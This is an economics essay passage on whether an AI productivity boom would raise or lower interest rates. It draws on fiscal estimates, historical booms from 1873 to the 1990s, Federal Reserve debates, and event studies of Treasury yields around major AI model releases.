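A more modest estimate comes from the past relationship between deficits and yields. *New Evidence on the Interest Rate Effects of Budget Deficits and Debt* (Laubach, 2009) compares the deficits CBO projects several years ahead with the interest rates investors expect at that time. Comparing deficits and rates in the same year would mislead, because deficits widen in recessions, when the Federal Reserve cuts rates. An earlier version of the paper (Laubach, 2003) finds that each extra percentage point of GDP in the projected deficit raises long-term rates by about 25 basis points. *The Impact of Debt and Deficits on Long-Term Interest Rates in the US* (Furceri, Goncalves and Li, 2025) adds twenty years of data and finds similar results, although the relationship was not stable over time.

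Plante, Richter and Zubairy, in *Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, find a smaller effect with data up to 2025. A one-point rise in the primary deficit raises the five-year rate expected five years from now by about 14 basis points, and a one-point rise in the ratio of debt to GDP raises it by about 3 basis points. The term premium accounts for roughly three-quarters of the debt effect, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting the Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt* (2025). Bi, Phillot and Zubairy, in *Treasury Supply Shocks*, also find that unexpected increases in debt raise yields through the term premium.

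Christensen and Rudebusch looked instead at days with important fiscal news. Those days account for only about 20% of the rise in the natural rate since 2020, but the measures they used exclude the term premium, where debt seems to have most of its effect.

Based on these estimates, an extra 0.1 percentage point of annual growth lowers long-term rates far less than Kung and his co-authors suggest. The 2024 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimates that this extra growth reduces the annual deficit by $71 billion by the tenth year. That is a little under 0.2% of GDP, which lowers long-term rates by about 4 basis points using Laubach's estimate and about 3 using Plante and colleagues' estimate.

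Investors may look further ahead than ten years. In a scenario from Kung and his co-authors where growth is half a point faster, debt reaches 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%, so each tenth of a point of extra growth lowers debt by nearly 10 points of GDP. If investors priced in that whole reduction today, at 3 basis points per point of debt, long-term rates would fall by about 30 basis points for each tenth of a point of growth. Bales also uses 30 basis points, for different reasons, and calls it an upper bound. In his simulations, debt reaches 185% of GDP in 2056 without AI. With 0.4 points of extra growth, it reaches 139% if interest rates don't change and 113% if they fall by 1.2 points.

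CBO already includes some growth from AI in its forecast, about 0.1 percentage points a year, according to Bales. Only growth beyond that would be good news for investors who rely on the forecast.

The Laubach and Plante estimates imply that ten years of budget savings from an extra point of growth would lower long-term yields by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Under the Ramsey rule with θ = 1, the same growth raises the real rate by 1 point, so better public finances would offset about a third of the rise. Subtracting the same amount from the half-point rise that Chow and colleagues found across countries would double-count the savings, because the yields they used already reflect any effect of growth on each government's finances.

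### Whether the government would keep the money

All these estimates assume that Congress lets the extra revenue reduce the deficit. In 2001, CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion, but tax cuts in 2001 and 2003, two wars, the financial crisis and the pandemic used them up. Kung and his co-authors point out that politicians feel strong pressure to cut taxes when money is plentiful and almost none to raise them when it is short. If Congress gave back all the extra revenue from AI, the fiscal effect on yields would disappear, and the government would still have to pay the higher real rates that growth brings.

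This time the government would have no surplus to use for tax cuts. Reason (2026) calculates that nearly doubling productivity growth would remove only a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit it projects for 2036 under current policies. But Congress cut taxes in 2025 despite large deficits.

Spending might also rise faster than the rules of thumb assume, because nurses and soldiers will want their pay to keep up with everyone else's (Baumol's cost disease). Health programs and the spending Congress sets each year will come to roughly 11.5% of GDP in 2036. If both grew in line with GDP, they would absorb nearly half of the extra revenue.

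AI could also move income from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly. If wages make up 60% of GDP and yield three-quarters of income tax and all payroll tax, CBO's figures for 2026 imply that the government takes about 20 cents of each dollar of wages and 9 cents of each dollar of other income. In Rachel's AI scenario, labour's share of income falls by 1.1 percentage points, which would cost the government about 0.13% of GDP a year. Ten years of the extra growth in that scenario would save it about ten times as much. A 10-point fall in labour's share would cancel nearly all of those savings. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports a Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030, but less if the gains go mainly to capital.

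Inequality among taxpayers has the opposite effect, because the rich pay higher tax rates. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, model several combinations of growth, inequality and job loss. If growth speeds up and only the richest fifth of households gain, federal debt after thirty years is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than it would otherwise be, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. The Center Square gives the same figure for a much harsher scenario, in which job losses are permanent and nearly all the gains go to owners of capital. Both results assume that Congress leaves taxes and benefits unchanged, but voters would probably demand more help for those who lose out.

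Supporting displaced workers could be expensive. Paying $30,000 a year to 1% of workers, about 1.7 million people, would cost $51 billion, most of what an extra 0.1 points of growth would save the government in its tenth year. An extra point of growth would save about $710 billion, enough to support 24 million people. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale Budget Lab finding that productivity growth of 2.5% a year would eventually shrink the debt relative to GDP, but only if the government gave displaced workers no support.

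The government's interest costs depend on when rates rise. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in all interest rates costs the government $324 billion over ten years in CBO's 2024 edition, slightly more than the $304 billion that 0.1 points of extra growth saves. The growth figure probably already allows for a gradual rise in rates. But if investors saw a boom coming and pushed yields up at once, the Treasury would pay more on every bond it refinanced, years before the extra tax revenue came in.

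Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve have added up several of these offsets, along with longer lifespans and an AI arms race. In their scenario, a very large productivity boom cuts the 2036 deficit by $2.2 trillion, but the offsets could cancel more than half of that (Bove, 2026, *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*). If half the savings remained, an extra percentage point of growth would lower yields by about 0.2 percentage points through public finances.

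### When a long bond works as insurance

The term premium depends on both how many bonds the Treasury sells and when bonds gain value. Long bonds gain value when inflation falls unexpectedly, so investors accept a lower yield on them if they expect low inflation to come with weak growth.

AI could break this pattern, because a surprise jump in productivity lowers inflation while people are getting richer. Suppose good news about AI raises consumption by 2% and bond prices by 8%, and equally likely bad news lowers both by the same amounts. With θ = 2, investors would want the bond to return about 0.3 percentage points a year more than a safe short-term loan, because it does well when they need the money least. If bond prices instead rose when consumption fell, investors would accept about 0.3 points less than the return on the loan.

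Workers whose jobs AI threatens, such as translators, would want to own a bond that gains value if AI improves faster than expected and they lose work. Shareholders in AI companies would not need that protection. The term premium could therefore fall if these workers hold most long-term bonds, directly or through their pension funds, and rise if the shareholders do.

Recent experience fits the shareholders' case better. Lustig shows that Treasuries usually rose when shares fell before 2020, but since 2022 the two have tended to move in the same direction. Supply shocks, such as energy shortages, can make them move together, and a jump in productivity is also a supply shock. Lustig thinks doubts about public finances also contributed, because ten-year bonds lost their value as insurance against falling shares while two-year bonds kept it. If so, AI could restore some of that value by improving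 the budget, even as its effect on inflation reduces it.

AI companies are also selling long-term bonds to pay for data centers, and these bonds compete with Treasuries for buyers. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimates that the companies could add up to one-eighth as much interest-rate risk to the market this year as the Treasury does.

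## What happened to yields in earlier productivity booms

Three earlier booms combined fast growth with low or falling inflation: the railway age after 1873, the 1920s and the late 1990s. Long-term nominal yields fell during the first two and ended the third about where they had started. Investors in the first two probably didn't expect prices to keep falling, so yields must have fallen mostly for reasons other than cheaper production.

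| | Output growth a year | Inflation a year | Nominal long-term yield | Real long-term yield | Monetary regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1873–1896 | about 2% | about −0.6% | 3.2% → 2.5% | 3.2% → 2.5% | Gold standard |
| United States, 1873–1896 | 3% to 4% | −1% to −2% | about 6% → under 4% | about 6% → under 4% | Gold standard from 1879 |
| United States, 1922–1929 | about 4% | about 0% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 4.3% → 3.6% | Gold standard, with some management by the Federal Reserve |
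| United States, 1997–2000 | over 4% | 2% to 3% | 6.6% → 6.7% | 3.4% → 4.3% | No link to gold, no formal inflation target |

The real yields in the first three rows assume that investors expected stable prices. The last row uses TIPS, so it needs no such assumption.

### The falling prices of 1873 to 1896

On a gold standard, the government promises to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. The money supply then depends largely on how much gold there is, and prices fall if output grows faster than money.

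Between 1873 and 1896, prices in many countries fell by about 2% a year while output grew by 2% to 3%, according to Bordo and Filardo (2004), *Deflation and Monetary Policy in a Historical Perspective*. They call this a "good" deflation because it came largely from higher productivity. Railways and new machinery made goods cheaper. Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and the Scandinavian countries also joined the gold standard, so more countries were competing for the same gold.

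It is hard to tell how much of the fall in prices came from technology. Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, used a statistical model to separate the effects of supply, money and other demand in the United States, Britain and Germany. Money explained nearly all the movement in prices, and supply explained most of the movement in output. But the model assumes that changes in supply have no lasting effect on prices, on the grounds that a country whose goods become cheaper will export more, receive gold in return and see its prices rise again. This works for one country, but not when productivity rises everywhere at once, because countries cannot all gain gold from each other. The model would then misclassify a worldwide fall in production costs as a shortage of money. Its money shocks do tend to hit all three countries together, as they would if this had happened.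 Bordo and Redish, in *Is Deflation depressing?*, conclude that both money and supply lowered prices before 1896.

Falling prices did not usually coincide with a slump. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) found that under the gold standard, output per person grew by 1.5% in years when prices fell and 1.6% in years when they rose. *Deflation and Depression* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2004) looked at 17 countries over more than 100 years and found almost no link between deflation and depression outside the 1930s. *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link* (Benhabib, 2006) points out that such a test could miss a link if growth rises with inflation when inflation is low and falls with it when inflation is high. Still, weak demand can't be the main reason yields fell for two decades. It probably contributed near the end, because banking panics and a severe recession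 hit several countries between 1890 and 1896.

### Why the real rate depends on what investors expected

Investors who expected prices to fall by 2% a year would have accepted a nominal yield about 2 points lower than if they had expected stable prices. We can check whether they did, because the deflation ended suddenly. After 1896, gold from new mines, above all in South Africa, turned falling prices into rising ones. Barsky and De Long (1988), in *Forecasting Pre-World War I Inflation*, compare the two periods. The real yields below follow from their averages:

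| | US railroad bonds, to 1896 | US railroad bonds, after 1896 | British government bonds, to 1896 | British government bonds, after 1896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal yield | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Actual inflation | −1.8% | 2.0% | −0.6% | 0.9% |
| Real yield if investors foresaw actual inflation | 6.5% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Real yield if they expected stable prices | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

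American inflation rose by 3.8 percentage points, yet nominal yields fell. If investors had foreseen the rise in inflation, they would have to have accepted a drop of nearly 5 points in their real return, which is hard to believe. They more likely expected roughly stable prices throughout.

An investor buying a long-term bond in 1890 could reasonably expect prices to rise again eventually, and they did. Barsky and De Long found that inflation in one quarter was almost no help in predicting inflation in the next. Bordo and Filardo explain that the gold standard also tended to correct itself. When prices fall, an ounce of gold buys more, so mining becomes more profitable, and the extra gold eventually raises prices again.

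A very attentive investor might have forecast inflation better. Barsky and De Long calculate that gold production alone should have led Americans to raise their inflation forecasts by at least 3 percentage points between 1890 and 1910. Irving Fisher complained at the time that the new gold had "caught merchants napping". Barsky and De Long are more forgiving, since nobody knew how quickly the South African gold would be mined, how long it would last or how much of it central banks would hold in reserve.

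Investors did respond to changes they expected in the value of money. *Searching for Irving Fisher* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2013) compares Austrian government bonds that paid in silver with ones that paid in gold. If the silver bonds yielded 5% and the gold bonds 4%, investors expected silver to lose about 1% of its value against gold each year. When this gap widened by a percentage point, the yield on Austria's paper-money bonds also rose by about a point in the long run. But the gap measures expected changes in the price of silver in gold, not in the prices of goods such as bread or coal. The result shows that bondholders took inflation into account, but it doesn't show that British and American investors expected deflation.

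With prices expected to stay stable, the fall in nominal yields between 1873 and 1896 was a fall in real yields, even though the economy was growing quickly. Lower risk could have caused the fall in American yields. Railroad bonds became safer as the companies matured, and the return to gold in 1879 removed the danger of repayment in depreciated paper dollars, though a popular movement to add silver to the currency later revived some of that fear. Neither change explains why yields also fell on British government bonds, which had been safe for generations.

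### Gibson's paradox

For two centuries, British bond yields moved with the level of prices rather than with inflation. Yields were high when prices were high, even if prices had stopped changing. Keynes named this pattern Gibson's paradox and called it "one of the most completely established empirical facts" in quantitative economics.

*Gibson's Paradox and the Gold Standard* (Barsky and Summers, 1985) found that between 1821 and 1913, a yield 1 percentage point higher was associated with a price level about 50% higher. This is a paradox because the price level should not matter to a lender. Someone who lends £100 and gets back £103 a year later has gained 3% in purchasing power if prices haven't changed, whether a loaf costs a penny or a pound.

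Their explanation starts from the fact that gold is an asset as well as money. Suppose an ounce of gold jewellery gives its owner as much pleasure each year as one bushel of wheat, and other assets return 4%. The ounce is worth 25 bushels, because 25 bushels' worth of other assets would also earn one bushel a year. If the return on other assets falls to 3%, the ounce is worth 33 bushels. But the government has fixed the price of gold in money, so gold can only become more valuable if wheat becomes cheaper. The price of wheat, and of everything else, has to fall by a quarter. (The true effect would be smaller, because people would turn some of their coins into jewellery and enjoy each extra piece less.)

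In this account, low real interest rates therefore cause low prices, which would explain why both fell between 1873 and 1896. The account also implies that a boom that raised the return on capital would have pushed prices up through the gold market, even as cheaper production pushed them down. The fall in yields would then be a sign that the return on capital was declining despite the new technology. Barsky and Summers found some support for this in dividend yields, which are closer to a real return than bond yields are and also tended to be low when prices were low.

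Chadha and Perlman (2014), in *Was the Gibson Paradox for Real?*, find the same pattern in several other countries but explain it through banks. When the natural rate falls, banks are slow to lower their lending rates, so borrowing becomes unattractive, spending weakens and prices fall. People need less money at lower prices, so reserves build up in the banks, which eventually cut their rates, leaving both prices and interest rates lower. Barsky and Summers object to earlier versions of this explanation because changes in the American money supply before 1914 came mostly from gold and not from bank lending, a difficulty that applies to this version too. Sumner (1993), in *The Role of the Gold Standard in the Gibson Paradox*, tested Barsky and Summers's own account against another theory based on the price of gold and found more support for the other theory.

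A third possibility is that investors expected prices to return to a long-run trend. *A Non-Paradoxical Interpretation of the Gibson Paradox*, a Bank of Canada study, uses this assumption to estimate British real rates. If prices in 1896 were 20% below trend and investors expected them to return to it over 20 years, expected inflation was about 1.1% a year. A nominal yield of 2.5% would then have been a real yield of 1.4%, so real yields would have fallen more than nominal yields during the deflation.

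In all three explanations, yields fell because real rates fell, not because falling prices led investors to expect deflation. The pattern was a feature of the gold standard. By the 1970s it had disappeared, and yields followed inflation.

### Fast growth and stable prices in the 1920s

Cars, telephones, radios and refrigerators spread rapidly in the 1920s, and American output grew about 4% a year from 1922 to 1929. Consumer prices rose about 5% between 1922 and 1926, then fell about 3% by 1929, ending almost where they began.

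Yields on long-term Treasury bonds fell from about 5.1% in 1921 to 4.3% in 1922 and 3.3% in 1928. Much of this decline was recovery from the First World War. The government had borrowed heavily to fight it, prices had roughly doubled, and central banks then raised interest rates to bring prices down. In the 1920s the government ran a surplus every year and cut its debt from about a third of GDP to a sixth. By Plante and colleagues' modern estimate, paying down this much debt would have lowered yields by about half a percentage point.

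Whether the real yield rose or fell again depends on what inflation investors expected. In 1925 and 1926, Treasury yields averaged about 3.8% and inflation about 1.7%, so the actual real yield was 2.1%. In 1927 and 1928, yields averaged 3.3% and prices fell by about 1.7% a year, so the actual real yield more than doubled to 5%. But for investors who expected stable prices in both periods, the expected real yield would have fallen by half a point.

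The second reading is more plausible, because the country was on the gold standard and prices had shown no clear trend since 1922. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ramsey rule, because share prices soared in the late 1920s, which suggests that many people expected to be much richer, yet long-term yields hardly rose. The Federal Reserve began raising short-term rates in early 1928 to restrain the stock market, but the long-term Treasury yield still reached only about 3.6% in 1929. Borio and colleagues describe the years before the crash as having strong productivity growth, low inflation, low interest rates and rapidly growing credit. The shrinking supply of Treasury bonds may have hidden some of the upward pressure from growth, but a large effect on real yields should still be partly visible.

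### What bond yields did in the 1990s

The late 1990s provide better evidence because the Treasury began selling inflation-linked bonds in January 1997, as the boom was gathering speed. Output per hour at American companies outside finance grew by 1.9% a year from 1971 to 1995. It grew by 3.1% a year over the next four years, according to Wolman (2026), *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*.

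Each January the Treasury issued a new ten-year TIPS. It sets the fixed interest rate on such a bond slightly below the yield that investors ask for at the auction, so these rates are a good guide to real yields:

| January | Nominal ten-year yield | Interest rate on the new ten-year TIPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 6.6% | 3⅜% | 3.2 points |
| 1998 | 5.5% | 3⅝% | 1.9 points |
| 1999 | 4.7% | 3⅞% | 0.8 points |
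| 2000 | 6.7% | 4¼% | 2.4 points |

Over the three years, the real yield rose by about 0.9 percentage points and breakeven inflation fell by about 0.8, so the nominal yield barely changed. This looks like what would happen if AI raised real rates while cheaper production lowered inflation.

The figures in between are less reliable. In 1998 Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and investors rushed into ordinary Treasuries rather than TIPS, which were new and hard to sell quickly. Hardly anyone expected inflation of 0.8% for ten years, so the figure for January 1999 mostly reflects the rush to safety. Survey forecasts are steadier. In early 1997, professional forecasters expected inflation to average about 3% over the next ten years, and in early 2000 they expected about 2.5%. Subtracting these forecasts from nominal yields gives a rise in the real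 yield of about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.9.

Technology was only one reason for lower inflation expectations. The Federal Reserve had been trying to bring inflation down since 1979, and by the late 1990s investors were more inclined to believe it would stay low. Musalem adds that trade was expanding and that a recession in Asia had sharply lowered commodity prices. Oil cost less than $12 a barrel at the end of 1998.

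The improving federal budget meanwhile held real yields down. The federal government went from a deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 1996 to a surplus of 2.3% in 2000, helped by lower military spending after the Cold War and tax revenue from the boom. By Laubach's estimate, a swing of that size in projected deficits lowers long-term rates by roughly 0.9 percentage points. Without it, the real yield might have risen by nearly 2 percentage points.

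In Wolman's figures, yields actually rose about three-quarters of a percentage point for each extra point of productivity growth, compared with the half point Chow and colleagues found across countries. Part of the rise came from the Fed, which was raising its own rate by early 2000.

Real yields fell before the productivity boom ended. Klein dates the boom from about 1996 to 2004 and puts average growth in output per hour at 3.6% a year, compared with 1.7% before. But in 2003 the ten-year TIPS yield averaged only about 2%. Share prices had crashed, the Fed had lowered its rate to 1%, and firms had cut their investment and no longer wanted to borrow as much. If AI followed the same course, real yields could fall when data center construction ended, even while the productivity gains were still arriving.

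### The Federal Reserve's debate in the 1990s

People who think AI should allow lower interest rates often point to Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. In 1996 unemployment was falling and a substantial minority of the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted to raise rates to prevent inflation. Greenspan persuaded them to hold the policy rate at 5.25%.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), Greenspan thought information technology was letting the economy grow faster without overheating. He also thought it was making workers afraid of losing their jobs to machines, so they asked for smaller pay rises. Official statistics at the time showed output per hour growing by just 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1996. Greenspan reasoned that productivity had to be growing faster than that, because wages were rising faster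 and prices were not. The government later revised the figure to 2.5%.

Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that productivity was probably accelerating but drew the opposite conclusion about interest rates. Wolman traces his argument through the Fed's meeting transcripts. In May 1997, Broaddus told the committee that real rates had to rise to stop households and firms from spending their future gains too early, which is much what Musalem now says about AI. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor, made a similar case. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, two economists connected with the Richmond Fed, wrote that year that real rates would have to rise at least one for one with trend productivity growth, which is the Ramsey rule with θ at 1 or more.

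For two years, events seemed to support Greenspan's view. Broaddus voted for higher rates in late 1997 and predicted that inflation would rise, but it kept falling. He admitted the error in May 1998 but argued that the Fed might still be holding the short-term rate too low, even though it looked high by past standards. In an investment boom, he reasoned, the return on capital is highest at the start and falls as firms build more of it, so short-term real rates should be higher than long-term ones. Instead, they were about equal. He was right to offer this only as a possibility, because a term premium can raise long-term yields and hide the slope he was looking for.

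In May 1999 Greenspan conceded that demand was growing faster than productivity and that the committee members who wanted to lean towards higher rates had the stronger case. The committee began raising rates in June and by May 2000 had lifted the policy rate by 1.75 percentage points to 6.5%.

Greenspan and Broaddus were mostly answering different questions. Greenspan was right that an unexpected gain in productivity would hold inflation down for a while, and that the Fed should not mistake the resulting growth for overheating. Broaddus was right that real rates would have to rise once people expected the gains to continue, but his timing was poor, partly because the Asian crisis lowered import prices just when he expected inflation to increase.

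Greenspan's policy was also tighter than its reputation suggests. The Fed did not cut rates while core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from about 3% towards 2%, and it even raised its rate to 5.5% in March 1997. As a result, the real policy rate was about 3% that year, as high as at the peak of the previous round of increases. The Fed cut its rate by 0.75 percentage points in late 1998, but Musalem stresses that it was responding to the financial crisis, not to productivity. It reversed the cuts within about a year. Klein thinks policy was still too loose and helped make the investment boom unsustainable.

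### How much the monetary regime explains

Under the gold standard, investors expected prices to return to roughly their earlier level, so years of deflation did little to lower yields. Nominal yields fell between 1873 and 1896 and again in the 1920s because real yields fell. In the 1990s, inflation expectations could fall because forecasters initially expected 3% inflation and the Fed had not committed to a numerical target. That decline in expectations offset the rise in real yields.

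The gold standard therefore explains why deflation had so little effect on nominal yields, but not why real yields fell during two booms and rose in a third. Explaining those changes requires looking at safer bonds, government debt, the demand for capital and perhaps the market for gold.

None of the three booms is a good test of what would happen if investors expected technology to lower prices year after year, as they might if total money spending were kept on a fixed path. The closest case is probably the United States in the decade before it returned to gold in 1879. The Treasury kept the money supply roughly constant while the economy grew, as Bordo and Filardo describe, so investors could foresee falling prices. Railroad bonds nevertheless yielded around 6% in the early 1870s. But lenders may have wanted that much because railroads often went bankrupt, as many did after the panic of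 1873, so this case doesn't settle the matter either.

### Which of these conditions hold in 2026

The present boom has more in common with the 1990s than with the other two, but several of the forces that held yields down then are missing:

| | 1996–2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Core inflation fell from about 3% towards 2% | 3.7% in August |
| Expected inflation over ten years | Fell from about 3% to 2.5% | 2.3% |
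| Federal budget | From a deficit of 1.4% of GDP to a surplus of 2.3% | Deficit of 5.8% of GDP |
| Oil | Under $12 a barrel in late 1998 | Over $100 a barrel in October |
| Fed's policy rate | 4.75% to 6.5% | 3.75% to 4.00% |
| Ten-year TIPS yield | Rose from 3.4% to 4.3% | Rose from 2.0% in May to 2.9% in December |

Productivity growth has picked up, though less clearly than it did in the 1990s. The Chicago Fed puts it at 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% from 2011 to 2019. The 1996 figures were later revised by a large amount, so the latest ones could also turn out to be too high or too low.

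Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argues that the right interest rate depends on whether people expect the boom. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) summarizes his view by comparing 1995 with 1999. In 1995 the gains were a surprise, so supply grew before people started to spend the proceeds, and rates could stay low. By 1999 everyone expected the gains to continue, and spending grew faster than supply. The present boom looks more like 1999 in this respect. An investor quoted by Klein calculates that AI companies' share prices already assume productivity will grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for the next five to ten years.

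Klein points out that repeating Greenspan's policy would mean higher rates. A real policy rate of 3% would require a nominal rate of 5.3% if people expect inflation of 2.3%, or 6.7% if the real rate is calculated by subtracting the past year's inflation, as the St. Louis Fed does for 1997. The comparison overstates how loose policy is today, because most economists think the natural rate is lower than it was in the 1990s. But Broaddus's test also suggests that policy is loose. In 1998 he worried because the real policy rate equaled the ten-year TIPS yield. Now the real policy rate is about 1.6%, using expected inflation, while the TIPS yield is 2.9%. Some of this gap is a term premium, so it doesn't prove that the Fed's rate is too low.

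Expected inflation also has much less room to fall than in 1997, because forecasters already expect inflation to be close to the Fed's target. Unless AI leads them to expect inflation below the target for years, another rise of 0.9 points in real yields would raise nominal yields by almost as much.

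## How bond markets have responded to AI news

Because bond prices change every day, economists can study how AI affects interest rates without waiting decades. In event studies, they measure how yields moved around dates when investors learned something about AI. If investors expect AI to speed up growth, consumption smoothing implies that real yields should rise when AI turns out better than expected. Instead, real yields have mostly fallen around the releases of leading AI models. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall, but other economic news probably explains part of it.

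### Yields around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi study the 30 days on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. More than half of these days are in 2025. These four companies most often had models near the top of Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

Investors sometimes learn about a model before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early. Investors may also need time after a release to work out what the model means for the economy. Andrews and Farboodi therefore track yields from 15 trading days (three weeks) before each release to 15 trading days after, then repeat this with 30 days on each side. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. They began to fall two to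 three weeks before the release and stayed lower for about six weeks after. TIPS yields also fell.

Labs release models so often that the windows overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on February 24, 2025 and GPT-4.5 three days later, so nearly every day in one window is also in the other. To avoid crediting the same fall to both, Andrews and Farboodi treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. This fully corrects for the overlap only if all releases affect yields in the same way. They accept that this may not be true but think an imperfect correction is better than none.

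### Made-up release dates

Yields often fall by 10 basis points over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. To see how easily this could happen by chance, Andrews and Farboodi ran the same calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in every calendar year as the real list. The p-value is lower when fewer random sets show a change as extreme as the real one. A p-value of 0.04 means that changes this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

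Random dates are a fair comparison only if labs don't time their releases in response to each other. But a lab may hurry out a model when a rival announces one, so real releases can come in clusters. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran another test that kept the real dates but shifted the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lined up with the wrong weeks. The test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so they dropped every release after July 7, 2025.

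They also looked at twelve different yields, seven on ordinary Treasuries and five on TIPS. With that many attempts, one yield might look significant by luck. To correct for this, they compare the largest change among the twelve with the largest change in each placebo run. The corrected p-values are:

| | 15 days, random dates | 15 days, shifted yields | 30 days, random dates | 30 days, shifted yields |
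|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 releases with good news about AI progress | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 releases with bad news about AI progress | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is only moderate. One of the four p-values is below 0.05, and correcting for the choice between two windows doubles it to about 0.08. The results are stronger for the releases with good news.

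### Releases that brought general AI nearer

Andrews and Farboodi use forecasts from the website Metaculus to tell good news from bad. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around 17 of the releases and to a later date around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

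A significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ, so it is more informative to test whether yields fell further when the forecast moved further. They did over the 15-day windows, where the correlation between the rankings of forecast moves and yield declines is 0.61 for the ten-year TIPS yield, and the corrected p-value for all twelve yields is 0.003. Over the 30-day windows, the correlation drops to about 0.2 and is no longer significant.

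Yields therefore fell most when AI seemed to be advancing fastest. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews calls the direction of the change "very, very surprising", referring to an earlier version of the paper that covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. The pattern also holds in the larger sample of 30 releases, which is some reassurance that it wasn't a fluke. But only seven of those releases came after the first version appeared in July 2025, too few to test separately.

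Bad news did not raise yields, although it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the "bad" releases contained some good news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones. However, the probability was already above 95% by the fall of 2023 and had little room to rise further, so these averages come almost entirely from the first few releases.

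Yields also kept falling over three years, which is odd. Investors who are repeatedly surprised by fast progress should come to expect it, and new models should then fall short of their expectations about as often as they exceed them. The average effect on yields would be close to zero. The continued fall means that either investors were slow to learn or something besides AI was lowering yields at those times.

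### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models on the list are closed, meaning people can use them only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. His sample contains 24 closed releases and 23 open ones.

The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The pooled effect across all 47 releases is roughly zero. The fall around closed models is highly significant, as is the gap between the two groups. The rise around open models is harder to distinguish from chance, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. The margins of error are slightly too narrow. In a check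 using random dates, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time.

Open and closed models use much the same technology, so their abilities alone can't explain why yields moved in opposite directions after their releases. Björkegren also divided the releases by how well the models performed, how close they were to the best model of the day and, for open models, whether a Chinese lab had made them. None of these made a consistent difference. He suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more kinds of firms to borrow and invest in their own AI. The dates of open and closed releases may also have coincided with different economic news.

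Björkegren finds no meaningful difference in how yields moved around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast earlier and releases that pushed it later, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. But half of his releases are of open models. If faster progress from closed models lowers yields and faster progress from open models raises them, the two effects would cancel in his combined sample. His estimates slightly fit this pattern but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

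### Three days instead of six weeks

A lot can happen to the economy in 31 or 61 trading days. Christensen and Rudebusch use a window of only three, from the day before each release to the day after. They argue that investors with money at stake have every reason to work out quickly what news means. Their sample is 26 releases up to September 2025, nearly all with the same dates as in Andrews and Farboodi.

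Their aim is to find out whether AI caused the rise in the natural rate since 2020. They estimate the natural rate for each day with four models, which remove the term premium from bond yields and, in two cases, the liquidity premium as well. What remains is the average real short rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Christensen and Rudebusch then add up the changes that took place around AI releases. They do the same for 52 dates with news about the federal budget, such as cost estimates and election results, and for meetings of the Federal Reserve. From each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, the changes in basis points were:

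| | Range of the four estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +96 to +147 | +116 |
| Around AI releases | −35 to −23 | −28 |
| Around budget news | +17 to +34 | +23 |
| Around Fed meetings | −39 to −6 | −23 |

The natural rate rose by more than a percentage point, but it fell around AI releases. The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause, because most of the rise happened between 2021 and 2023, and investors paid little attention to AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

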